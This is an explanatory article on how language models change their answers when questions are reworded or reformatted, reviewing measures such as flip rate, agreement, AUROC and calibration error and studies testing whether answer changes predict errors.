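# Prompt Paraphrase and Format Sensitivity as a Predictor of Language Model Errors

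## What does it mean for a model to be sensitive to wording and format?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to give different answers when the form of a question changes but its meaning stays the same. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" mean the same thing, so a reliable system would give the same answer to both. Language models often answer rephrased questions inconsistently. Researchers study this both as a defect in itself and as a possible warning sign, since an answer that depends on the phrasing may be one for which the model has no firm basis.

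### From a prompt to an answer

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the formula for classifiers, and language models use the same one.

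Suppose that a model gives the letters A to D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 on a question with four options, and ignore every other token. The probabilities are about 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the model answers A. Rewording the question changes the scores, because every token of the prompt enters the computation. If the score of A falls to 1.2 and that of B rises to 1.4, then B has a probability of 46% and A has 38%, so the model answers B.

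The table shows the changes that concern researchers here, on a single question.

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth | B |
| Reworded | Which city is Australia's capital? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth | B |
| Options reordered | What is the capital of Australia? A. Canberra B. Perth C. Sydney D. Melbourne | A |
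| Laid out differently | QUESTION: what is the capital of australia? (1) Sydney / (2) Canberra / (3) Melbourne / (4) Perth | 2 |

The rewording is a paraphrase. The other two are format changes, which alter the layout, the labels or the order of the options. Reordering needs careful scoring because the letter of the right answer changes. A model that answers B to both the original and the reordered version has switched from Canberra to Perth.

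Chance and bad paraphrases can also make answers differ, so a careful study has to rule them out. Many systems draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. (Comparing answers to a repeated prompt is a rival method called repeat sampling.) Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed this randomness with deterministic decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. To catch paraphrases that asked for something slightly different, they had a language model check each one against its original and another program check that each version implied the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, asked the same thing. In any such study, a few of the changed answers are therefore probably correct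 answers to a slightly different question.

### Counting the changes

For example, a model might be asked a four-option question in five wordings, with the options in a fixed order, and answer A, A, B, A, A. The majority answer is A. The five answers form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Six pairs agree because both answers are A, and the other four disagree because they pair the B with an A.

| Measure | What it records for one question | If A is right | If B is right |
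|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | whether any version receives a different answer from the others | yes | yes |
| Agreement rate | share of pairs of versions with the same answer | 6/10 | 6/10 |
| Average accuracy | share of versions with the right answer | 80% | 20% |
| Any-version score | 1 if at least one version receives the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| All-versions score | 1 if every version receives the right answer | 0 | 0 |

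For a set of questions, the flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and the other measures are averaged over the questions. Neither the flip nor the agreement rate depends on which letter is correct.

Studies use these names differently. Some count a flip only when the answer to a reworded prompt differs from the answer to the original. In the example, that gives four flips if the lone B came from the original wording and one if it came from a rewording. Faghih and colleagues call the flip rate defined here the "non-determinism rate", and it reached 47% for one small model on a set of school mathematics problems. On factual questions, however, they compare only the grades "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so two different wrong answers do not count as a flip. Their "prediction flip rate" instead measures how often the majority answer over the paraphrases is wrong when the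 original answer was right, or the reverse.

The flip rate also depends on how many versions the tester tries. Imagine a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently for each version. It will flip on 18% of questions with two versions, on 41% with five and on 65% with ten. The expected agreement rate stays at 82% throughout. Comparing flip rates from studies with different numbers of versions is therefore a mistake, and an easy one to make. (Some studies report Fleiss' kappa, an agreement statistic that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance.)

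The any-version score has a similar weakness. Faghih and colleagues treat it as an approximate ceiling on what a model knows, because the model can produce the right answer under some phrasing. This interpretation is somewhat plausible for free-form answers but much less so for four-option questions, where a model that guesses randomly each time would get at least one of five versions right on 76% of questions.

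Accuracy alone does not show whether a model fails on certain problems or on certain wordings. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) illustrates this with imaginary models that all score 80% on problems with five paraphrases each. One model solves four out of five problems in every wording and fails the fifth in every wording. Another solves every problem in four of its five wordings. The first seems unable to solve certain problems, while the second seems to trip over phrasing. The paper distinguishes them by the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of a problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, this probability is θ² + (1 − θ)², averaged over problems. It equals 1 for the first model and 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for the second, the lowest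 value possible at 80% accuracy. The five-version example above also has θ = 0.8 if A is right, but its agreement rate was 0.6 because it compared only different versions, while the formula allows the same wording to be drawn twice.

### Scoring a warning signal

The usual measure of how well disagreement predicts error is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that incorrect answers tend to have higher confidence scores than correct ones. Other papers, such as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation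 in Large Language Models* (2026), define it as how often an incorrect answer has higher uncertainty than a correct one, which gives the same number.

Suppose the signal is the agreement rate over five versions of each question, and there are five questions. In the original wording, the model answered three correctly, with agreement rates of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4, and two wrongly, with rates of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher rate in five (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the wrong answer with a rate of 0.6 had been the same in every wording, its rate would be 1.0. Ties count as half, so in this small sample that one stable error would lower the AUROC to 4/6, or about 0.67.

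AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, whereas calibration error measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Guo and colleagues give the example that if a system makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. To compute the error, one groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 22 (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

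A signal can score perfectly on one of these measures and badly on the other. A model that is right on 70% of questions and assigns 0.7 to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores can't pick out the errors. A signal that gives every right answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, but its 0.8 should not be read as a probability, because every answer with that score is wrong.

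### Testing without an answer key

Both of these measures require the right answers, but disagreement can be measured without them, which is most of its appeal. A company that runs a model on its customers' questions has no answer key, but it can ask each question in five ways and compare the answers. When a question has exactly one correct answer and the model gives two different ones, at least one of them is wrong.

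Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) make the general argument in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and we know this before anyone plays a match, even if we can't tell which one. They applied the same reasoning to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. Rotating or mirroring certain boards, which makes no difference to the game, changed the engine's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Such cases were rare, but finding them did not require knowing the true value of the positions.

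The argument has two limits. First, matching answers don't prove that a model is correct, since it can make the same mistake every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes confident errors as the most dangerous failure and the one that a model's own uncertainty signals miss. Second, a flip proves only that at least one version got a wrong answer. In the five-version example, if A is the right answer, four out of five users would have received a correct reply. Logic alone cannot settle whether the answer a particular user sees is more likely to be wrong when the model flips.

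The method is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for ordinary software whose output is hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so getting different distances when running the program in both directions exposes a bug.

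*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this to language software with a toolkit named CheckList. Its invariance test changes an input in a way that should not affect the label and counts a failure if the prediction changes, so it needs no labeled data. Swapping one place name for another in unlabeled tweets about airlines should not change their sentiment, but Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of the tweets and Amazon's on 14.8%. These results are for products from 2019 and 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest, but this form of test is still used.

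Metamorphic tests look for errors without labeled answers by checking whether a model's outputs follow a rule, but they raise false alarms. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports that his group ran about 560,000 of these tests on three language models, using 36 rules. The simplest rule is that paraphrasing the input should not change the output. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the group's tool, gives an example in which GPT-4o answered a reading question with "unknown" and an equivalent version of it with "cirque", so at least one answer had to be wrong. When the group checked more than 900 violations by hand, only about 62% were real faults. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) attributes some of the false alarms to tasks with several right answers. For example, David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space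 Oddity". The same paper found that tests with labels catch more faults overall, which is a good reason to use an answer key when one is available.

### Where the measurement of consistency began

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests whether models give the same facts when the wording changes. It uses 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network. A pair of patterns might read "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...", and the model has to fill the blank from a list of candidates. The consistency score is the agreement rate described earlier, taken over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of the n patterns for a relation. The paper leaves out relations with several right answers, because a model can name Albania as a neighbour of Greece in one sentence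 and Bulgaria in another without making a mistake. The strictest score counts a fact as known only if the model gives it for every pattern.

The best model tested, a version of Google's BERT, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1% of pairs. It got 48.1% of facts right with the standard pattern and 29.5% right with every pattern. Pairs agreed 65.2% of the time when at least one pattern produced the right answer, and 48.1% of the time when none did. Answers therefore varied more when the model lacked the fact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use variation as a warning of errors. But when no pattern produced the right answer, nearly half of the pairs still agreed on a wrong one. For example, the model named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in each of three wordings, although the right answer, Yahoo, was in the question.

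Elazar and colleagues also included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent while knowing almost nothing, and developers now train models to give consistent answers. Does a change of answer under rewording or reformatting predict that the answer is wrong? And is consistency still informative once training has rewarded it?

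## How often do answers change when only the wording or format does?

Rewording a question seldom changes a model's overall score much, but it often changes the answers to individual questions. The most detailed evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who tested 13 models on random samples from four datasets: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions), and GSM8K and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). The models ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

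To make the paraphrases, the group gave each question to GPT-4.1-mini with a randomly chosen hint, such as to reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms or adopt a casual tone. They then discarded paraphrases whose wording was too close to the original, keeping only those where the number of shared words divided by the length of the shorter text was below 0.8. For example, "Which city is Australia's capital?" shares two of its five words with "What is the capital of Australia?", so it scores 0.4 and is kept. "So what is the capital of Australia?" contains all six words of the original, so it scores 1 and is discarded. Finally, they applied the checks for equal meaning described earlier, which left about eight paraphrases per problem on GSM8K.

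### Steady scores, unsteady answers

For most models and datasets, average accuracy over the paraphrases was within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest difference was 7.3 points. Average accuracy can stay about the same even when answers to individual questions change, so the table gives the share of questions on which a model's answers to different versions received conflicting grades.

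| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 47.2% | 39.2% | 31.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.2% | 29.9% | 28.5% | 31.8% |

Llama-3.1 8B looks stable on SimpleQA only because it declined to answer 96% of the questions in their original wording, and repeated refusals count as consistent answers.

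Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because the gains and losses cancel out. The clearest case in the paper is Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its percentages work out to 65 correct answers out of 385, both in the original wording and when each question takes the majority grade over its paraphrases. Yet the grade changed on 89 questions, or 23%. The model lost a correct answer on 22 of them and gained one on another 22. The remaining 45 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

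Half of the 23% has nothing to do with whether the answer was right, so that figure needs some care. But the model lost 22 of its 65 correct answers, which means a third of its successes depended on the original phrasing, and that seems to me the more worrying number.

The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose majority grade differs from the original grade. It generally falls as models get larger. In the Qwen-3 family, it fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one on GSM8K, and from 21.9% to 13.7% on TruthfulQA. The 14-billion-parameter model, however, had a slightly lower rate than the 32-billion-parameter one on both datasets.

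Qwen-3 models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Averaged over the four datasets, this improved both accuracy and consistency, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of question. With reasoning, the mismatch rate of the 8-billion-parameter model on TruthfulQA fell from 15.7% to 8.0%, and that of the smallest model on GSM8K fell from 17.7% to 12.5%. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the rate of the 32-billion-parameter model from 15.0% to 20.5%, and that of the smallest model from 9.1% to 28.4%. This is probably because a model can rework a sum but cannot deduce an obscure fact it never learned. The smallest model also declined 90% of the SimpleQA questions without reasoning and only 38% with it, so it had many more answers that could change.

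### Right once or right every time

The gap between the any-version and all-versions scores is another way to see the instability. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. It answered 85.7% correctly in at least one wording and only 58.5% in every wording. On SimpleQA, the three figures were 38.3%, 49.2% and 25.0%. The gap was widest for models of middling ability. Qwen-3 4B, for instance, scored 35.7% on the original TruthfulQA questions, 63.0% on at least one version and 16.9% on all of them. (For GSM8K, the paper's tables give two different all-versions scores for GPT-4.1, 70.0% and 87.2%, so I leave the mathematics results aside here.)

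Faghih and colleagues tried to bring seven models closer to their any-version scores by having them paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but most of those six also gave many more incorrect ones. Qwen-3 8B went from 2.7% to 4.0% correct and from 48.3% to 76.3% incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. That looks more like extra guessing than better recall. Only GPT-4.1 improved with almost no increase in wrong answers, going from 39.4% to 41.8% correct.

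### Rewording multiple-choice tests

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which leave less room for a new wording to produce a new answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, keeping the options and their order fixed. Accuracy fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

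The stable ranking is less reassuring because six of the 34 models averaged 24% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. Their scores were also nearly identical on every benchmark, as one would expect if each always gave the same option number. A model that does this would stay at the bottom of the ranking however the questions were worded.

Testers can also reword the answer options, which matters a great deal under one common scoring method. The tester computes the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as its choice. An unusually phrased option then gets a low probability even if the model knows the fact. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect by training one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, then testing each set in the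 language it was trained on.

On a set of easy science questions, the smallest English model scored 71.6% and its Spanish counterpart 66.3%. When both models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%, so the five-point gap probably came from the scoring rather than from what the models knew. The researchers then reworded only the correct options and kept whichever wording the model assigned the highest probability. This raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 8 points, while rewording only the wrong options lowered it by about 12.

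These two results are closer to upper limits than to typical effects, because the researchers picked the most favorable of several wordings. Their proposed remedy, ParaEval, gives every option the same advantage by scoring each one by the best of up to six wordings. It brought the gaps between models with the same training material below one point. The problem also appeared in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

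### Layout and the order of options

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that layout changes with no bearing on the meaning could move accuracy by up to 76 points. This is the best-known figure about formatting, but it is a maximum from models that are now several generations old, and it doesn't describe what usually happens. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) documented sensitivity to the order of options in multiple-choice questions.

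The order of answer options still affects much stronger models. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 61 models on medical benchmarks. It ran almost all the multiple-choice tests three times, once with the options in their original order and twice with them shuffled, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Small models tended to be more sensitive to the shuffling, but some frontier models were sensitive too.

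The models in this study sampled their tokens at random, so two runs would differ a little even if the options weren't shuffled. To measure this, the researchers reran three frontier models with the options in a fixed order on M-ARC, a small benchmark with noisy scores.

| Model | Gap between best and worst run, options shuffled | Gap, same order each time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 11 points | 2 points |
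| GPT-5.1 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 points | 2 points |

The order of the options clearly mattered for Grok 4, but more than half of the apparent effect for GPT-5.1 occurred without any shuffling. Both columns also give total scores, which can hide many changes that cancel out, as in the TruthfulQA case above. Warner and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed.

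### Did the paraphrase change the question?

When a paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, a model is not wrong to change its answer. Counting such changes is the most obvious way to overestimate sensitivity, and the Maryland data suggest that this matters most for the best models.

On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the paraphrases, the lowest figure of the four datasets. So roughly one paraphrase in thirteen may have asked a different question, perhaps because it left out a condition of the problem. All 13 models lost between 3 and 6 points of average accuracy on this dataset, and the strong ones lost about as much as the weak ones. A model that solves 95% of the original problems could lose up to 7 points from bad paraphrases alone. Bad paraphrases could therefore explain GPT-4.1's entire drop, although nothing in the paper shows that they do.

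Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, which kept a paraphrase only if GPT-5 also judged it equivalent. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. The mismatch rate of Llama-3 8B fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, and that of the smallest Qwen-3 model rose slightly. But GPT-4.1 fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1-mini from 2.7% to 1.4%. The group concludes that its findings do not depend on the filter. The overall pattern did hold, but the stricter filter removed a third to a half of the apparent instability in these two GPT models.

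A single bad template can do even more damage, because it affects every question that uses it. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) test whether language models that judge text return the same verdict when the instruction changes but the text does not. They found that one instruction in an earlier version, which they withdrew, had reversed the meaning of the answers and inflated the measured disagreement of every judge. The new version automatically checks that both instructions in a pair allow the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question. The paper prints all forty pairs for readers to inspect, but nobody has independently confirmed that the instructions in each pair mean the same thing.

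Scoring can also make an answer appear to change when it hasn't. Warner and colleagues noticed early on that their grading program marked correct choices as wrong when a model ignored the requested layout, so they rewrote it to accept the letter, the text of the option or both. In the JudgeSense results, one Claude Sonnet judge gave the same verdict under both wordings only 58% of the time when choosing the more relevant of two passages. But it refused about 25% of those requests and returned unreadable output for another 22%, so the low agreement should not be attributed to wording.

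### Would the answer have changed anyway?

The remaining alternative is chance, since some answers would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. To account for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues sent each item to the same judge four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. They then subtracted the rate at which the judge agreed with itself when the prompt was unchanged from the rate at which its verdicts agreed between the two wordings. A negative result means that rewording changed verdicts more often than repetition did.

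The study tested 25 judges on 880 human-labeled items from existing datasets. The tasks were to decide whether a statement is true, rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and pick the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses. The table shows four judges on the coherence task.

| Judge | Agreement between two wordings | Agreement on an identical prompt | Difference in points |
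|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 99.8% | −20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 91.6% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 84.0% | 90.2% | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.6% | 67.0% | −5.4 |

The control matters because ratings can change even when the prompt stays the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its rating on 38% of the summaries after a rewording, but it also changed its rating on 33% when the prompt was identical. For Claude Haiku, nearly all of the change came from the wording.

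The table doesn't show that DeepSeek is the least sensitive judge, because random decoding can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a judge can only say yes or no, and says yes with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under another. If it draws its answers at random, its answers to the two wordings agree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Two answers to the same wording agree with probability 0.82 for the first wording and 0.52 for the second, or 0.67 on average, so the difference is 0.42 − 0.67 = −0.25. If the same judge always gives its more probable answer, it always says yes under the first wording and no under the second. Agreement between wordings is then 0 and agreement within a wording is 1, so the difference is −1, four times as large as under random decoding, although the judge's preferences are the same.

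In general, if p and q are the probabilities of each possible answer under the two wordings, the expected difference is −½ Σ(p − q)², summed over the answers. Randomness pulls p and q closer together, which shrinks this difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek's self-agreement on coherence is below that threshold, so its coherence result doesn't show whether wording matters.

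Among the results that pass the rule, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. The loss for coherence is larger mostly because of its five-point scale, on which a rating can change from 4 to 3 when a yes-or-no verdict would stay the same. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and models from the same company tend to behave similarly. After allowing for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers regard as meaningful in practice.

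The Maryland study has no such control. Faghih and colleagues relied on deterministic decoding to rule out chance, but 24 of the 25 JudgeSense judges ran at a temperature of zero, the usual setting for deterministic decoding, and some still gave different answers from run to run on about a third of the items for one task. Chance is probably a minor problem for the open models, most of which the Maryland group could run on its own machines. It may account for an unknown part of the instability in the four GPT models, which the group reached through an online service.

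The setting in which a model runs also affects how often its answers change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that wraps a model so it can carry out longer tasks), its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. A flip rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

### What is known about the newest models

Evidence on the strongest recent models is limited. The newest commercial model in the Maryland study's main results is GPT-4.1. Warner and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they shuffled answer options and did not reword questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the most recent judge models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.7 Flash but no OpenAI model, and they reworded only the instruction, not the item. None of these studies measures how often the latest flagship models change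 their answers when a user rephrases a question.

Extrapolating from smaller models is risky. The Maryland results suggest that instability falls with size, but Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Qwen-3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found no consistent gain in stability. On the relevance task, the largest model lost the most agreement. The two studies differ in what they reword and in how they treat chance, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, rewording the instruction lowered agreement on coherence by 18 points for Claude Opus 4.7, which is far more capable than any of the three Qwen-3 models.

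## Are the answers that change more often wrong?

On most tests, question-by-question comparisons with an answer key show that a model is wrong more often where its answer changes than where it stays the same. The link is only moderate, and researchers disagree about whether rewording a question predicts errors better than asking the same question again.

### From changed answers to a warning

A tester writes several versions of a question, collects the model's answer to each, and computes how well the answers agree. The tester then ranks the questions by that score, or treats any answer that scores below a set threshold as suspect. Repeat sampling works the same way except that the prompt never changes.

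Studies measure agreement in different ways. If the five answers are again A, A, B, A, A, the most common answer has a share of 0.8 and the agreement rate over pairs is 0.6. Some studies instead use entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each answer, which is 0.50 here. Entropy is 0 if all five answers agree and 1.61 if all five differ, so high entropy means low agreement. With so few answers, the choice of measure matters little, because the three measures never put two possible splits of the answers in opposite order. Five answers can split in only seven ways, from all alike to all different, so many questions tie, which limits how finely any of the measures can rank them.

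### Early tests of rewording

Portillo Wightman and colleagues proposed in *Strength in Numbers* (2023) that testers could estimate a model's confidence from how often its answers agree across prompts. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) tried a version that an ordinary user could carry out by hand, testing three small open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In general, a second copy of the same model rewrote each question ten times, following one of four instructions. The mildest instruction was to swap in synonyms, and the most drastic, "expansion", was to make the question longer and more detailed. Decoding was deterministic, so only the rewriting could change an answer. The majority answer became the prediction, and its share of the ten answers became the confidence estimate.

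The table shows the results with synonyms for Mistral 7B, the strongest of the three models. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's confidence in each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). It penalizes both wrong answers and misplaced confidence, and lower is better.

| Test | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority over rewordings | AUROC of agreement | Brier score, trusting every answer | Brier score, using agreement |
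|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.846 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| ARC-Easy | 86.6% | 75.3% | 0.931 | 0.269 | 0.297 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.5% | 55.2% | 0.796 | 0.690 | 0.592 |

The AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.95 across all the models, tests and instructions. Yang and colleagues emphasize the comparison with a user who trusts every answer completely. That baseline has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so any informative signal beats it.

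The fall in accuracy is the bigger problem. Mistral's accuracy dropped by more than ten points on each test, and the group suspects that rewriting destroyed the meaning of some questions. In one example, the original asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the expanded version asks which organ or region does so "through enzyme secretion". Two of the four options mention enzymes, but the correct one, saliva in the mouth, does not.

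Damage of this kind probably makes the signal look better than it is. If ten rewrites spoil a question in ten different ways, the model will tend to give answers that are both wrong and inconsistent, and the errors this creates are especially easy for the signal to detect. The Brier score counts these extra errors, and on ARC-Easy, Mistral's score was worse with rewriting than when the user simply trusted its original answers. Scores improved in most comparisons for the Llama 2 models, which were much less accurate initially. With synonyms on ARC-Easy, the 13-billion-parameter version's Brier score improved from 0.767 to 0.580, but the 7-billion-parameter version's worsened slightly, from 0.656 to 0.672.

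### Does rewording beat asking again?

Rewording a question takes more work than asking it again, because someone has to write and check the new versions. It is therefore more useful to compare rewording with repeat sampling when both use the same number of answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mapping from Meaning*, using 1,000 questions from each of two factual datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected a fixed number of answers per question and spread them over different numbers of wordings. For their signal, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how widely the answers scattered.

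| Answers per question | How they were spent | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 wording, 6 answers | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 6 wordings, 1 answer each | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 1 wording, 12 answers | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 4 wordings, 3 answers each | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 wordings, 2 answers each | 0.864 | 0.720 |

These figures are for GPT-3.5, averaged over five runs that typically differed by about one point. Six answers to six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers to a single wording, so adding a new wording helped more than adding another answer to the same one. The paper calls this improved calibration, but AUROC measures ranking. Unlike the small models Yang and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 did not lose accuracy on paraphrased questions.

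The advantage depended heavily on the model. Cox and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base model has only learned to continue text, while Meta trained the chat model further on human ratings of its replies. With twelve answers per question, using six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, going from 0.875 to 0.881 and from 0.778 to 0.779, but it was higher with one wording than the chat model's was with six. Rewording seems to have recovered part of a signal that the further training had weakened.

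Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) reached the opposite result in *Is This Your Final Answer?* They compared four signals on 16 models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1. The signals were repeat sampling, their own version of the 2023 paraphrase method, the confidence each model stated as a number, and a new signal called cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

C3 adds a short, neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For instance, it puts "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. The model gives 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with an added sentence, and C3 measures how similar the two sets of answers are. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 16 models.

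| Benchmark | What it tests | Repeat sampling | Paraphrase agreement | Stated confidence | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| FActScore | facts in generated biographies | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval | writing code | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |
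| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| MMLU statistics | school statistics, multiple choice | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |

C3 scored best on all six benchmarks, and paraphrase agreement scored 0.009 to 0.034 below repeat sampling on each. Stated confidence was close to useless. No signal averaged as high as 0.6 on the MMLU statistics questions, though the signals did work there for a few models. Paraphrase agreement scored 0.757 for the largest Llama but 0.456 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, slightly worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues found that the models consistently gave the same wrong answer on a sizeable cluster of questions in this benchmark.

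On SimpleQA, paraphrase agreement ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.773, but its scores were not usable as probabilities. Its calibration error was 0.411, and repeat sampling was nearly as bad, at 0.393.

### How far to trust the disagreement

The evidence that repeat sampling outperforms paraphrasing is weaker than it looks, because some of the detailed results have an odd pattern. On SVAMP, the AUROC of paraphrase agreement is exactly 0.020 lower than that of repeat sampling for every one of the 16 models, and its calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher. On HumanEval and SimpleQA, the size of the gap varies from model to model, but for any given model it is the same on all four measures in the paper, apart from rounding. Two separate measurements would not differ so evenly, and the paper doesn't explain the pattern.

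The other three benchmarks do not show this pattern, so they are a better guide. Repeat sampling also beats paraphrasing on these, by 0.030 on FActScore and MMLU statistics but only 0.009 on CommonsenseQA, where paraphrasing did better for five of the 16 models and tied for one.

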